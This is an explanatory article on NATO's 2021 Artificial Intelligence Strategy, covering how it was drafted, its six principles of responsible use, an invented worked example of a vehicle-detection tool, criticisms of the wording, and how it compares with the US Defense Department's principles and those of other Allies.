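# NATO's 2021 Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Its Six Principles of Responsible Use

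## How the strategy was drafted and what it says

NATO's Artificial Intelligence Strategy is the alliance's common policy for developing and using artificial intelligence (AI) in defence. NATO defence ministers adopted it on 21 October 2021 as the alliance's first AI strategy. It centres on six Principles of Responsible Use, which the members and NATO itself commit to follow: lawfulness; responsibility and accountability; explainability and traceability; reliability; governability; and bias mitigation. NATO has published only a summary of the document. In July 2024 NATO leaders endorsed a revised strategy, which kept the six principles.

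NATO is a military alliance of North American and European states, founded in 1949, whose members, called Allies, have promised to defend one another. There were 30 Allies when ministers adopted the strategy, and there have been 32 since Sweden joined in March 2024. The alliance decides by consensus, so any one government can block a text. The Allies build and own most of the forces and equipment that NATO would use in a war, while the NATO Enterprise (the alliance's own headquarters, commands and agencies) owns comparatively little. Stanley-Lockman (2021), in *Responsible and Ethical Military AI*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, points out that AI development also happens mainly at the national level and that NATO is not a regulator. A NATO strategy on AI is therefore mostly an agreement among governments about what each will do with its own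 systems.

The published summary does not define AI. NATO staff were already using a definition from the alliance's science organisation, repeated in NATO's magazine *NATO Review* (NATO, 2020), which describes AI as the ability of machines to perform tasks that typically require human intelligence, such as recognising patterns or making predictions. NATO counts AI among the "emerging and disruptive technologies" that it expects to change warfare. Interoperability is the ability of different countries' forces and systems to work together. *Defence cooperation in artificial intelligence* (Christie, 2022) gives the fuller military definition, in which units provide services to one another and can use the services they receive. International humanitarian law governs conduct in armed conflict, including who and what may be attacked.

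### Drafting, 2018 to 2021

NATO's senior civilian and military bodies took up these technologies in 2018. On 22 March that year General Denis Mercier, who led Allied Command Transformation, the NATO command responsible for adapting the alliance's forces, spoke to NATO's ambassadors and military representatives at Genval in Belgium. Much of the speech, recorded in full in *SACT's opening remarks to the NAC/MC Away Day* (Mercier, 2018), was about opportunity. AI could scan large volumes of information for signs of a coming crisis, for example, or help staff sort the survey returns on which NATO bases its defence planning, a job they still did largely by hand. But Allies were adopting the technology at different speeds, and Mercier warned that legal, ethical and political differences, as well as technical ones, could lead to different levels of adoption and "endanger our capacity to operate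 together". He suggested that NATO might come to need an AI strategy, though the questions that prompted this were mostly about who owns the data nations hand over and what private firms may do with it.

A second informal workshop followed in October 2019. That month, Stanley-Lockman records, Allies agreed on a roadmap for emerging and disruptive technologies that named "legal and ethical norms" among the matters to consider. Leaders agreed to it at their London meeting in December. According to NATO's *Innovation and technology* page, the roadmap covered seven areas: data, AI, autonomy, quantum technologies, biotechnology and human enhancement, hypersonic technologies, and space.

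Steven Hill, NATO's legal adviser until February 2020, wrote that spring that the alliance had no agreed policy on AI and that discussions were at an early stage. His paper, *AI's Impact on Multilateral Military Cooperation*, suggested some possible reasons. Governments were already debating autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva, and states are often reluctant to take positions on a new technology if doing so might constrain innovation or put those who obey the rules at a disadvantage. France, Germany and the United States had all published AI strategies or principles with similar vocabulary, but Hill thought it unclear whether they would apply the words in the same way to a specific military system, a difficulty that a shared text would not remove by itself.

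In July 2020 Secretary General Jens Stoltenberg set up an advisory group of 12 experts from companies and universities. Its first annual report, in March 2021, made four main recommendations, on technological literacy, innovation centres, financing and partnerships. None concerned rules for the use of AI, so they don't show whether the group influenced the six principles.

The AI strategy followed directly from a February 2021 decision by defence ministers to endorse "Foster and Protect", an overarching strategy for all seven areas. It aimed to foster the adoption of technologies with both civilian and military uses, and to protect them and the Allies from adversaries. David van Weel, the assistant secretary general for emerging security challenges, explained the next steps in a March interview published in C4ISRNET's *Artificial intelligence leads NATO's new strategy for emerging and disruptive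 tech* (2021). Each area would get its own strategy, and the first two, for AI and data, were due by the summer. Van Weel expected them to cover technical standards, principles of responsible use and export controls.

By April officials were preparing questions for the member states. "We have agreed that we need principles of responsible use," van Weel said, as quoted in Defense News' *NATO tees up negotiations on artificial intelligence in weapons* (2021). The questions were whether a system falls within NATO's legal mandate, whether it is free of bias, and whether an operator can learn why an autonomous vehicle did something and turn it off if it misbehaves. They anticipated much of the final list of principles. Van Weel also expected different rules for different systems, with less scrutiny for an algorithm that sorts office data in Brussels than for an autonomous weapon, and a set of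 quantifiable principles that companies could check their products against.

The strategy missed its summer deadline, and NATO gave no public reason for the delay. In July NATO (2021) reported that it was still "finalizing" the strategy, with principles of responsible use at its core. On 27 September Deputy Secretary General Mircea Geoană told a Bulgarian conference that the strategy would set the standard for ethical use of AI in defence. NATO's *Deputy Secretary General* (2021) highlights accountability and governability from the speech. Ministers agreed the text on 21 October, and NATO (2021) announced it together with the alliance's first policy on data exploitation.

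The published summary leaves out some of what van Weel had described in the spring. It has no guidance on export controls, no quantified principles and no graded rules, since the six principles "apply across all types of AI applications". It is not known whether the full text is more specific.

### Who wrote it

No author's name appears on the strategy. The best evidence about its origins concerns Edward Hunter Christie, a NATO official from 2014 to 2020 who finished as deputy head of the Innovation Unit. NATO created that unit and a Data Policy Unit in 2019, inside the division that van Weel later led. In an endnote, Stanley-Lockman credits the person who wrote NATO's internal White Papers on AI and autonomy with championing a two-part approach, "dynamic adoption" and "responsible use". The endnote cites Christie's *NATO Review* article of November 2020, which has both phrases in its title.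 The White Papers are not in circulation.

That article is the closest thing to a public draft of the strategy's reasoning. Its central argument is that adopting AI and governing it are complementary. For instance, a principle of governability implies that engineers must build in ways to detect unintended behaviour and shut a system down, and that work helps officials define more exactly what the principle should require. The article in NATO's magazine also identified existing sources to draw on, namely commitments by several Allied governments and 11 guiding principles from a United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons, in which Allies took part. Christie called these a baseline for further consultations among Allies. The published summary gives nearly the same sources for the six principles: "Allied approaches and relevant work in applicable international fora".

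In 2020 Christie was the Innovation Unit's liaison with the staff of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the US Congress. Christie left NATO that year, before the 2021 negotiations, so others must have finished the text. Christie and Zoe Stanley-Lockman later wrote the *NATO Review* article on the strategy, which appeared on 25 October 2021, four days after the strategy was adopted.

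Allied governments were certainly consulted, since NATO adopts nothing without their agreement. But the public record does not show who drafted the strategy in 2021, what earlier drafts contained, or which Ally asked for or resisted any of the six principles. NATO's timeline mentions a consultation with parliamentarians, civil society and outside experts in 2020, but this was for NATO 2030, a much wider reform agenda. The US Department of Defense had prepared its five ethical principles more openly. Its advisory board spent 15 months on them, with public consultations and listening sessions. The timeline lists no comparable exercise for the NATO principles.

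### Why NATO wanted principles

Interoperability is the best-documented motive. Mercier raised it as a concern in 2018, and the published summary gives it as the purpose of the principles, which are meant to provide "coherence". Stanley-Lockman explains how an ethical disagreement could become a military one. Two Allies that hold their AI systems to different standards may field them under different legal authorisations and rules of engagement, and one may refuse to operate alongside a system it regards as unsafe or unlawful. The stricter country may also contribute fewer systems to a joint operation, and its partners may conclude that it is not taking its share of the risk to life. Hill saw trust as the underlying issue, because some Allies could see AI that speeds up warnings and decisions as a way around the consensus rule and the political control of the North Atlantic Council, NATO's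 main decision-making body, and might turn against the technology.

This may not have required common principles, since NATO has long managed with members bound by different treaties and national laws. Hill describes its tradition of "legal interoperability" as pragmatic. Each state must act lawfully under the rules that apply to it, and no single body of law has to cover everyone. The 2021 principles stay close to that tradition by leaving existing national and international obligations untouched. NATO describes them as a "baseline" for Allies, some of which already had principles of their own. This made agreement among 30 governments easier, but it left open the problem Hill had raised, that governments can sign the same words and apply them differently.

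Public trust was another reason. At a December 2021 event, after the strategy's adoption, van Weel said he had met people on panels who did not trust the military with AI, and called this "something we need to address". Publication was part of the remedy. "We are not known, at NATO, for publishing a lot," van Weel remarked, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. Van Weel also argued that the Allies are trusted users because they are democracies. The other part of the answer to distrust was a promise of checks, under which the principles had to be verifiable and engineers had to build them in from the first idea to delivery. This promise is the stronger argument because a sceptic can test it.

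Competition with authoritarian states was another concern. Mercier had cited Chinese supercomputing, Russian plans to robotise 30 percent of the country's military capacity, and Vladimir Putin's remark that the leader in AI would rule the world. Officials later extended this competition from technology to rules. In a March 2021 speech reported by NATO (2021), Geoană wanted global norms to be shaped by freedom, democracy and the rule of law, "and not by those who seek to undermine them". Van Weel hoped that 30 countries applying the same standards would influence industry and, through it, standards elsewhere. The rivalry also limits how far NATO will bind itself. Van Weel favoured regulating military AI but warned against rules that would leave Allies unable to defend themselves, for example against an AI-guided drone swarm attacking a city, which van Weel believed only AI could counter.

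### Aims and provisions

The summary that NATO published runs to a few pages. It gives the strategy four aims:

1. to lead by example and encourage the responsible development and use of AI for defence and security;
2. to speed up the adoption of AI in military capabilities and improve interoperability;
3. to protect and monitor the Allies' AI technologies and their ability to innovate, which includes putting the six principles into practice;
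4. to identify and guard against malicious use of AI by states and other actors.

The summary pairs adoption with restraint, as Christie's article did. It also borrows the article's three categories of use, which came from the RAND think tank. "Enterprise" AI covers functions such as finance and personnel, where a failure does little immediate harm. Mission support covers logistics, maintenance and intelligence. Operational AI works in the field, where failure may be lethal. Christie had suggested that the categories could help prioritize principles by risk. In the summary, they only show the range of uses that must be responsible.

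Test centres are the strategy's main practical measure. National centres "could" support the work under DIANA, the Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic, which NATO was then still setting up to help start-ups. One or more NATO AI test centres would develop best practices for Allies. Van Weel envisaged centres alongside universities, where Allies developing AI together could have it checked against agreed protocols.

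The strategy commits NATO to carrying out "appropriate risk and/or impact assessments" before it deploys AI. It makes no matching commitment for the Allies, which own most of the systems in question, although the reliability principle does commit them to testing.

The provisions on interference assume that hostile states and groups will look for flaws in Allied AI. Allies and NATO "must strive" to protect it from manipulation and sabotage, and should develop security certification, including audits that stress-test a system. The strategy also warns that AI can create weaknesses in critical infrastructure, and that adversaries may use disinformation to stir up public distrust of military AI. Allies undertake to counter such efforts, with "strategic communications" where appropriate. This treats distrust as something an enemy may manufacture, whereas Van Weel's fellow panellists had doubts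 of their own. NATO also commits to working with international standards bodies so that military and civilian AI standards are consistent.

NATO states in its 2024 revision that the 2021 strategy had "four Aims and six Outcomes", but the published summary includes only the aims. It is hard to judge from outside how much else the summary leaves out. The missing outcomes matter because they were presumably the results by which NATO meant to judge its progress, while the aims are broad enough that almost any activity would serve them. The revision lists nine outcomes, some updated from 2021 and some new, but does not mark which are which, so the original six cannot be recovered from it.

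## What each of the six principles requires

The six principles take up about 200 words of the published summary. They are a political commitment about the AI applications that Allies and NATO "develop and consider for deployment". They have no legal force, as Liivoja (2025) notes in *Principles of Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence and Applicable International Law*, which compares seven national and international sets of principles for military AI.

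The commitment covers every kind of AI application at every stage, from design and the collection of training data to use in the field and later updates. A tool that passed its first tests must therefore still meet the principles after its makers retrain it or a unit takes it to a new country. Because the principles are only a baseline, an Ally with stricter rules keeps those rules, and no Ally can use the principles to excuse breaking a treaty.

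The phrase "develop and consider for deployment" is more naturally read to include software that a government buys ready-made, since leaving it out would be a strange gap in a text about responsible use. But a narrow reading could exclude it, and the problem is real enough that NATO, in its 2024 revision, listed the governance of civilian products in military settings among the issues needing attention.

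### Lawfulness

The lawfulness principle requires Allies to obey domestic and international law when they build or use AI. It specifically mentions "international humanitarian law and human rights law, as applicable". Allies already had to obey the law, but Liivoja explains the separate principle by saying that obeying the law is necessary but not sufficient for responsible use.

A developer first has to work out which rules a system's use will involve. *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict* (Sari and Evans, 2026) describes a range from software that schedules vehicle maintenance, which is unlikely to raise any question under humanitarian law, to software that nominates targets, which almost certainly will. For a weapon, the obvious evidence of compliance is a legal review before it enters service. For software that only advises, it would be a record of which legal decisions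 rely on its output and how the people making those decisions check that output.

No review can turn the law into a technical specification, because states deliberately left much of it open. For example, an attacker must give civilians effective advance warning unless circumstances do not permit, but the rule does not define "effective" or list the circumstances. Sari and Evans explain that this openness lets one rule work in very different battles. It also lets governments disagree about what the rule requires, and therefore about what the lawfulness principle requires.

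Liivoja reads "as applicable" as a hedge on human rights law. The phrase is partly just accurate, since different bodies of law apply in different settings. A surveillance tool on a peacetime border, for example, falls under human rights law and not the law of war. But Allies also disagree about how far human rights treaties bind their forces abroad and in combat, and the phrase lets each government keep its own position.

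### Responsibility and accountability

The principle of responsibility and accountability requires "appropriate levels of judgment and care", a phrase from US policy, and says that "clear human responsibility shall apply in order to ensure accountability". Liivoja separates two ideas in it: how far people must be involved in building and using a system, and who answers for the consequences. Accountability is the looser term, and means that someone can make a person or body explain and justify its conduct. Responsibility means blame for a breach. A state is responsible for any breach of international law attributable to it, but the tests for convicting a soldier or commander are more complicated, and the principle does not address them.

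In practice, the responsibility principle requires naming who is responsible for what. Street and Bjelogrlic (2024), in *Applying Responsible AI into Military AI Products and Services*, write as AI developers working within NATO, though in a personal capacity. They want each project to define its roles, including a commander who owns the operational need, a model owner, developers, and reviewers, who may have to come from outside the team if the risk is high. A list of these roles and the people in them, with a log of who approved what, would be good evidence of compliance.

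Gadek (2024), in *Unreliable AIs for the Military*, uses a fictitious case to show how responsibility can become unclear. University researchers write software that helps a drone find and put out forest fires. A start-up makes the software more robust and sells it, a defence company builds it into an armed quadcopter, and a captain guarding a headquarters abroad can switch on a mode that attacks whatever the drone spots in an area. The researchers could hardly have foreseen this use. Gadek places most, if not all, of the responsibility on the captain. The NATO principle requires responsibility to be clear but allows it to lie anywhere along the chain, so it is compatible with Gadek's answer and with several others.

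The word "appropriate" also leaves open how much human involvement is required. At a minimum, it should rule out nominal human control. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, by Boardman and McNeish of Britain's defence laboratory, uses that term for cases where a person is there mainly to satisfy a policy. That person lacks the time, understanding or power to change the outcome, and so cannot fairly be held accountable for it.

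### Explainability and traceability

The principle of explainability and traceability requires AI applications to be "appropriately understandable and transparent", including through review procedures and validation by NATO or an Ally. Explainability means that people can understand what a system does, and traceability means that an inspector can later reconstruct how its makers built it and with what data. The evidence for traceability is mostly written records of data sources, tests and design decisions.

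The level of understanding an operator needs is less obvious. Humanitarian law requires no particular level of technical knowledge, and Liivoja points out that a soldier does not need to know the physics of projectiles. But a commander has a legal duty to take constant care to spare civilians, and can hardly do so without knowing what a system can and cannot do. On this view, operators need to know a system's limits and usual errors, and its developers need to know much more.

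*Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (Anneken, Burkart, Jeschke and colleagues, 2025), a white paper by the defence company Hensoldt and the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, describes a possible explanation. In its scenario, a submarine's surveillance software cannot classify a boat as military or civilian. It shows the operator a heatmap for each label, marking the parts of the image that raised the score. The "military" heatmap highlights a harpoon, and the operator can see that the boat is a fishing boat. This is a design study, not a field trial. According to the white paper, such methods have limits, especially when a system combines several kinds of AI. Street and Bjelogrlic add that explanations usually rely on approximations of a model's inner workings, so a plausible explanation may still be wrong.

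### Reliability

Reliability has the most concrete wording of the six principles. Each application must have "explicit, well-defined use cases", and Allies must test its safety, security and robustness within those uses throughout its life. A developer should be able to produce a statement of intended use, test results for that use, and monitoring data collected after deployment.

Monitoring matters because a model learns patterns from past data, and those patterns go out of date if the enemy changes its camouflage. Street and Bjelogrlic call this problem drift. With Gadek's quadcopter, the failure occurs earlier, in testing. Its makers run all their field tests on one airfield, with people in grey or black clothing standing in the middle of it, and then certify the drone as fit for service.

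The principle does not set a level of reliability or specify how closely tests must resemble the battlefield. Liivoja also notes that neither NATO's principles nor any of the other sets mentions predictability, which the International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed as a way to tell acceptable autonomous weapons from unacceptable ones. A system can be reliable without being predictable, since it may perform well on average in trials and still fail in ways that its operator cannot foresee.

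The reliability principle assumes that an AI system has a defined purpose, which fits newer AI badly. NATO's 2024 revision of the strategy describes foundation models, the large models behind today's chatbots, as "multi-purpose". An Ally could comply by approving such a model for one task at a time, but would then lose much of the flexibility that made the model attractive.

### Governability and the 2022 autonomy plan

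Governability requires a system to allow "appropriate human-machine interaction" and the detection and avoidance of unintended consequences. People must also be able to take steps, "such as disengagement or deactivation", when the system behaves in unintended ways. Good evidence of governability would be a trial in which operators notice a fault and stop the system in time, preferably while communications are poor.

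The governability principle goes further than the law in some respects. Liivoja gives the example of a system that tends to cause friendly fire, which breaks no rule of humanitarian law but is plainly a governability problem. The principle also supports an attacker's legal duty to cancel or suspend an attack on learning that the target is not a military one, since the attacker cannot do that if nothing will stop the weapon.

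Governability requires that someone be able to step in when a system behaves in unintended ways, but not that a person approve each use of force. A weapon working as intended could therefore select and attack targets without a further human decision and still meet this principle, provided the attack was lawful.

Boardman and McNeish offer a fuller way to judge whether human-machine interaction is "appropriate". They draw on NATO research that breaks control into six dimensions, all matters of degree: freedom of choice, the ability to change the system's behaviour, time to do so, understanding of the situation, understanding of the system, and the ability to predict what it will do. They also explain that live supervision can fail when an enemy jams the link, an incoming missile leaves no time, or there are more drones than people to watch them. People then have to exercise control in advance,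 by limiting where, when and against what a system may act and by programming conditions under which it aborts. An automatic abort may be the only way to disengage the system if the link is down.

In October 2022 NATO published a summary of its autonomy plan, which applies all six principles to "AI-enabled autonomous systems". The principles already covered every type of AI, so this mostly confirmed their scope. An older defensive gun that fires automatically under fixed rules may fall outside them, but the boundary is hard to draw because the 2021 summary does not define AI. For lethal autonomous weapons, NATO also undertook to align with the guiding principles endorsed in 2019 by the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty restricting particular weapons. Under those principles, humanitarian law applies fully to such weapons, and people cannot transfer accountability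 to machines.

The plan sets no maximum level of autonomy and adds no requirement for human approval. Its summary does not use the term "meaningful human control". However, a later study by NATO's Science and Technology Organization found broad consensus that such control is necessary, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *NATO report on human control in military AI*. Boardman and McNeish report that governments have still not agreed on a definition.

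### Bias mitigation

The last principle requires "proactive steps" to "minimise any unintended bias" in AI applications and in data sets. The published summary singles out bias against individual traits such as gender and ethnicity. *EDT and the Gender Perspective*, a sheet from the gender adviser's office in NATO's International Military Staff, gives the example of facial recognition, which could make men "hyper-visible as targets" whether or not they are fighters, while misrecognising women and minorities more often.

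Bruun and Bo (2025), in *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI*, describe two ways bias can cause harm. A system may mistake civilians for threats, for instance because its designers treated prepaid phone cards as a sign of enemy status when migrant workers also use them heavily. It may also fail to detect civilians. If the training data include few people in wheelchairs, software that estimates how many civilians are near a target may miss them. Bias can also affect data about equipment. Street and Bjelogrlic give the example of damage records that come only from equipment that survived, which contain little information about the failures that matter most.

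The word "unintended" is sensible because a target-recognition system is supposed to treat tanks and buses differently. In the phone-card case, however, the designers intended the rule but not its effect on migrant workers. A government that looked only at the rule could call the bias deliberate and therefore outside the principle. It makes more sense to look at the effect, though the wording allows either reading.

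To show compliance, a developer could break down error rates by group, place and season, and document where the data came from. Bruun and Bo consider it nearly impossible to remove all bias, so the aim to "minimise" it is realistic. They also argue that reducing bias may be a legal obligation under the duty to take constant care. NATO's 2024 revision less realistically calls for data that "does not include unintended bias".

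### An invented example

Suppose an Ally has a tool that flags military vehicles in drone footage. The example is invented, but its arithmetic is typical of searches for something rare. Of 10,000 vehicles in the footage, 100 are military. The tool correctly flags 95 of them and wrongly flags 2% of the other 9,900. In snow, it still finds 95 of the military vehicles but wrongly flags 5% of the others.

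| | Clear weather | Snow |
|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles flagged | 95 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
| Other vehicles wrongly flagged | 198 of 9,900 | 495 of 9,900 |
| Total flags | 293 | 590 |
| Share of flags that are right | about 32% | about 16% |

The supplier could truthfully advertise 98% accuracy in clear weather, because the tool labels 9,797 of the 10,000 vehicles correctly, but a tool that never flagged anything would score 99%. Real figures need the same care. *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets* reports that in older tests the US military's Maven software identified about 60% of objects, while human analysts identified 84%. A commander can't tell from either figure how many flags were false.

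Under the principle of lawfulness, nobody may treat the tool's flag as permission to attack. Sari and Evans distinguish between labelling a vehicle, which is a factual finding, and deciding that it is a lawful target, which is a legal one. For example, the tool could correctly flag a military ambulance, but the ambulance would still be protected from attack. Attackers must also do everything feasible to verify a target, so someone must look at the footage again if there is time. The law sets no percentage at which the tool becomes good enough to rely on.

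The responsibility principle requires the Ally to make clear who decides whether to use the tool in snow and who checks its flags. At ten seconds per flag, the checks would take about 49 minutes in clear weather and 98 in snow. If the checker has only half an hour, human control is close to nominal, but the principle sets no minimum time. Under explainability, the checker should at least know that most flags are wrong. The Ally decides whether a table of error rates is enough or the tool must also produce heatmaps.

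Under the reliability principle, which gives the firmest answer, a unit whose tool is approved for clear weather should not rely on it in snow until someone has defined and tested that use. After testing, the Ally may still approve the tool even if only 16% of its flags are right. That could be reasonable for deciding where analysts look first and indefensible for choosing targets. The Ally could also make the tool stricter, but none of the six principles determines which version is better. If the change cut false flags in clear weather to 99 but the tool then caught only 80 military vehicles, about 45% of its flags would be right. It would also miss 20 military vehicles instead of five, and one of those might be about to fire on friendly troops.

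To meet the governability principle, operators must be able to notice when snow changes the tool's behavior and switch it off. They can easily monitor for a doubling of flags, but an enemy column could also cause one, so they would need to check samples. The Ally decides when they should switch the tool off. To meet the bias mitigation principle, the Ally would have to find out which vehicles make up the 198 false flags. If most are farm trucks from one minority region, people there bear most of the risk, and the 2% average hides this. The snow problem counts as bias if the Ally defines bias as any skew in the data, but not if it considers only personal traits.

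### Where the principles conflict

Street and Bjelogrlic observe that more complex models are generally harder to interpret, but that the best performance often requires complexity. In the example, a simpler model that analysts could follow might wrongly flag more civilian vehicles. Street and Bjelogrlic want developers to measure this trade-off, but an Ally still has to decide how many extra errors to accept for a clearer explanation.

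Reducing bias can conflict with privacy, which human rights law protects. Bruun and Bo warn that collecting representative data on a local population may require more surveillance of it. Governability can similarly conflict with security, since an enemy could hijack a remote off switch. The principles set no order of priority for such cases, except that an Ally must still meet its existing legal obligations.

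### Criticism of the wording

Liivoja's main legal complaint is that such principles mix up legal duties, the means of fulfilling them, and good practice. International law may not strictly require traceability, for example, though traceability helps a state comply with the law and investigate accidents. A commander reading NATO's list cannot tell which parts belong to which category. Liivoja would prefer any future treaty to spell out each principle and its relation to existing law rather than repeat a list of "-ilities".

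Sari and Evans make a related criticism of British guidance, in which one key document has almost 50 paragraphs on ethics but only three on law. Companies have no duty of their own to make their products comply with the law of armed conflict, so they may spend years developing a system that the armed forces cannot lawfully use. NATO's lawfulness principle is little more help to them, since it lists the relevant bodies of law without explaining what a designer must do to comply.

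The technical criticism is harsher. Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* argues that developers are building AI-enabled weapons and decision aids without following the systems engineering practices that apply to conventional weapons, and that the results do not match the talk of "responsible use". This is mainly a failure of practice, but vague wording makes it easier, because an engineer cannot test whether software is "appropriately understandable" until someone turns the phrase into a requirement.

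The best defence of the wording is that it had to suit every Ally and every kind of AI. Any Ally could have blocked a text that overrode its own rules. A common threshold would also make little technical sense. CSIS's *Calibrating NATO's Vision of AI-Enabled Decision Support* notes that no master benchmark exists for AI's general performance and warns against a one-size-fits-all approach. Liivoja thinks that phrases like "appropriate" human involvement raise as many questions as they answer, but suspects that nobody could write a more exact rule that would hold for all systems. Even without numerical thresholds, a shared baseline has some value because it gives Allies common headings for aligning their doctrine, procedures and legal frameworks, as Stanley-Lockman recommends.

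This defence is convincing on thresholds but weaker on procedure. NATO could have required each Ally to set its own acceptable error rate before fielding a system, write it down and share it with its partners. The principles do not require this, and NATO left such detail to later work on certification and self-assessment. Two Allies could therefore both follow the principles while one accepted the vehicle tool at 16% and the other rejected it, and they could discover the difference only when they had to rely on each other's flags.

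## How the principles compare with those of the United States and other Allies

Much of the wording that critics find vague comes from the United States. The US Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020, 20 months before NATO's strategy, and each has a counterpart in NATO's list. Comparing the two lists shows which parts of the American text 30 governments accepted and which they changed. The origin of the wording has mattered more since January 2026, when the Pentagon issued a new AI strategy that does not mention the five principles.

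### How the United States made its principles

The US Department of Defense asked the Defense Innovation Board, an independent committee of outside advisers, to propose its AI principles. The board began its 15-month study in July 2018. Its proposal, *AI Principles*, reports input from more than 100 experts and almost 200 pages of public comments. The board held two public listening sessions at universities and three roundtables with participants including retired four-star generals, human rights lawyers, arms control activists and prize-winning AI researchers. It also tested the draft on realistic policy scenarios in a tabletop exercise and a classified session.

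Officials from "close partner nations" took part through an informal working group that met monthly, according to Stanley-Lockman. The board did not name the countries in its proposal, so it is unclear how many were Allies or whether they changed anything in it. But the American text may have contained some Allied thinking before NATO borrowed from it.

Defense Secretary Mark Esper adopted the principles four months after the board proposed them, with several changes. The department made the text firmer by replacing the board's "should" with "will". It also required "relevant personnel" to understand a system, while the board had mentioned only technical experts. Other changes weakened the text. The board wanted people to remain responsible for the outcomes of AI systems as well as for their development and use, but the department left out outcomes. The board also wanted systems that people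 could switch off or that could switch themselves off, and the department left out the automatic shutdown.

The US Department of Defense's AI principles date from the first Trump administration. The official announcement, *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, describes them as closely aligned with that administration's work on trustworthy AI. The Biden administration kept them, and in May 2021 Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks reaffirmed them and set up a senior council to speed up their use. *Responsible AI*, a web page of the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, describes the department as the first military in the world to adopt such principles. Stanley-Lockman found in August 2021 that no other country had yet followed.

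### The two texts side by side

| Subject | US ethical principles (2020) | NATO principles (2021) | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | No separate principle. The introduction cites the Constitution, US military law, the law of war and treaties | **Lawfulness:** national and international law, including humanitarian and human rights law, "as applicable" | New principle |
| Responsibility | **Responsible:** "DoD personnel" exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible for development, deployment and use | **Responsibility and accountability:** the same "judgment and care", with "clear human responsibility" to ensure accountability | Adds accountability; drops the reference to personnel |
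| Understanding | **Traceable:** "relevant personnel" have an "appropriate understanding" of the technology, with "transparent and auditable methodologies", data sources and design documentation | **Explainability and traceability:** applications are "appropriately understandable and transparent", with verification and validation by NATO or Allies | Adds explainability and validation; drops relevant personnel, auditable methods and design documentation |
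| Reliability | **Reliable:** "explicit, well-defined uses", with lifelong testing of safety, security and effectiveness | **Reliability:** "explicit, well-defined use cases", with lifelong testing of safety, security and robustness | Adds certification procedures; replaces effectiveness with robustness |
| Control | **Governable:** the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to "disengage or deactivate" a system that misbehaves | **Governability:** the same ability to detect and avoid, and to take steps "such as disengagement or deactivation" | Adds human-machine interaction; makes the off switch an example |
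| Bias | **Equitable:** "deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias" in AI capabilities | **Bias mitigation:** "proactive steps" to minimise unintended bias in AI applications and data sets | New name; adds data sets |

The most important omissions are in the second and third rows. The American text requires particular people to exercise judgment and to understand the technology. In NATO's version, the Allies promise that their applications will have certain qualities, but the text places no duty on anyone below the level of a government. An American inspector could ask whether the analysts using a tool understood it and whether its makers' methods were open to audit. Under the NATO text, the inspector would ask whether the tool was "appropriately understandable", but the text does not specify to whom.

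Leaving out the personnel is understandable, since NATO has no authority to assign duties inside 30 defence ministries, each with its own chain of command. The omission of "auditable" is harder to explain, since each Ally could have used its own auditors. France already wanted its most critical military AI, including weapons, to be auditable. The security audits that the published summary proposes elsewhere would not fill this gap, because they would not show how a system's makers built it.

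The change to governability is smaller but could matter in a dispute. The American text requires the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behavior, while NATO's requires only the ability to take steps, with disengagement and deactivation as examples. An Ally could therefore argue that another step, such as restricting the system to a smaller area, was enough. This flexibility is useful when a sudden shutdown would itself be dangerous, as with a drone in flight.

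NATO's additions are mostly improvements. Checking data sets for bias is sensible because many biases start there, and the mention of certification suggests a possible way to enforce the reliability principle. The new name for the bias principle is also more accurate, because the American name, "Equitable," suggests a fair result, while the principle requires only steps to reduce bias.

Stanley-Lockman, writing before NATO published its list, thought that having a separate principle on law was partly a matter of presentation, because legal compliance runs through all five American principles. This is mostly right, but in practice people often quote a list of principles without its introduction, and NATO's list still mentions law when quoted that way. NATO also names human rights law, which the American announcement covers only as far as it is part of treaties or other existing law.

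### Where other Allies stood

In the same 2021 study, Stanley-Lockman sorted five other Allies by how fully they had set out their views. France's were "articulated", those of the United Kingdom and Canada "emerging", and those of Germany and the Netherlands "nascent". The ranking reflects how much each country had published, so a low rank does not mean a country cared less about ethics.

France had published a military AI strategy in 2019 but had not adopted a list of principles. The strategy's main idea was "controlled AI". The ministry would decide during design how critical a system's function was, and hold more critical systems to higher standards of safety, security and explainability. Control also had a political meaning that the American and NATO principles lack. The strategy treated dependence on foreign technology as a loss of control, and described a "stranglehold" on AI by China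 and the United States. An American system could therefore satisfy all six NATO principles without counting as controlled under the French strategy.

Britain's defence laboratory had a voluntary guide for contractors on ethics and safety. Canada had an ethics checklist for any new military technology, which could show that a project was risky but included little advice on what to do next. Canada's defence department also had to follow the government's civilian rules on automated decisions, which required an impact assessment. The United States developed its principles with much less civilian regulation in place.

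In Germany, the foreign ministry took the lead, and debate focused mainly on autonomous weapons and arms control. Outside government, Airbus and a Fraunhofer research institute tested the European Union's civilian checklist for trustworthy AI on plans for a future combat aircraft system and found most of its questions applicable. The main Dutch document was a research report on risks, including dependence on foreign technology companies. Stanley-Lockman thought that several smaller Allies might be waiting for a common text before forming their own views, in which case NATO's list would be their starting point rather than an addition to existing policy.

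Stanley-Lockman had found only one country with adopted principles for defence, yet two months later NATO said that "some Allies already have national principles of responsible use". NATO may have been counting civilian principles, unpublished ones, or looser documents like the French strategy.

Britain had agreed to NATO's principles in 2021 but adopted its own list in June 2022, in a Ministry of Defence policy called *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*. Its five principles are human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. The British list has no separate principle of lawfulness or governability, although its responsibility principle requires defined means of human control. It also restores a requirement NATO had dropped, that "relevant individuals" understand a system and its outputs. Human-centricity, which requires an assessment of a system's good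 and bad effects on people, has no direct equivalent in the American or NATO lists.

### Did NATO copy the American list?

NATO credits "Allied approaches" and international forums in general for its principles, but the main source for five of the six was clearly American. The American and NATO texts list the principles in a different order but share phrases such as "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and "detect and avoid unintended consequences", which two groups of officials are very unlikely to have arrived at independently.

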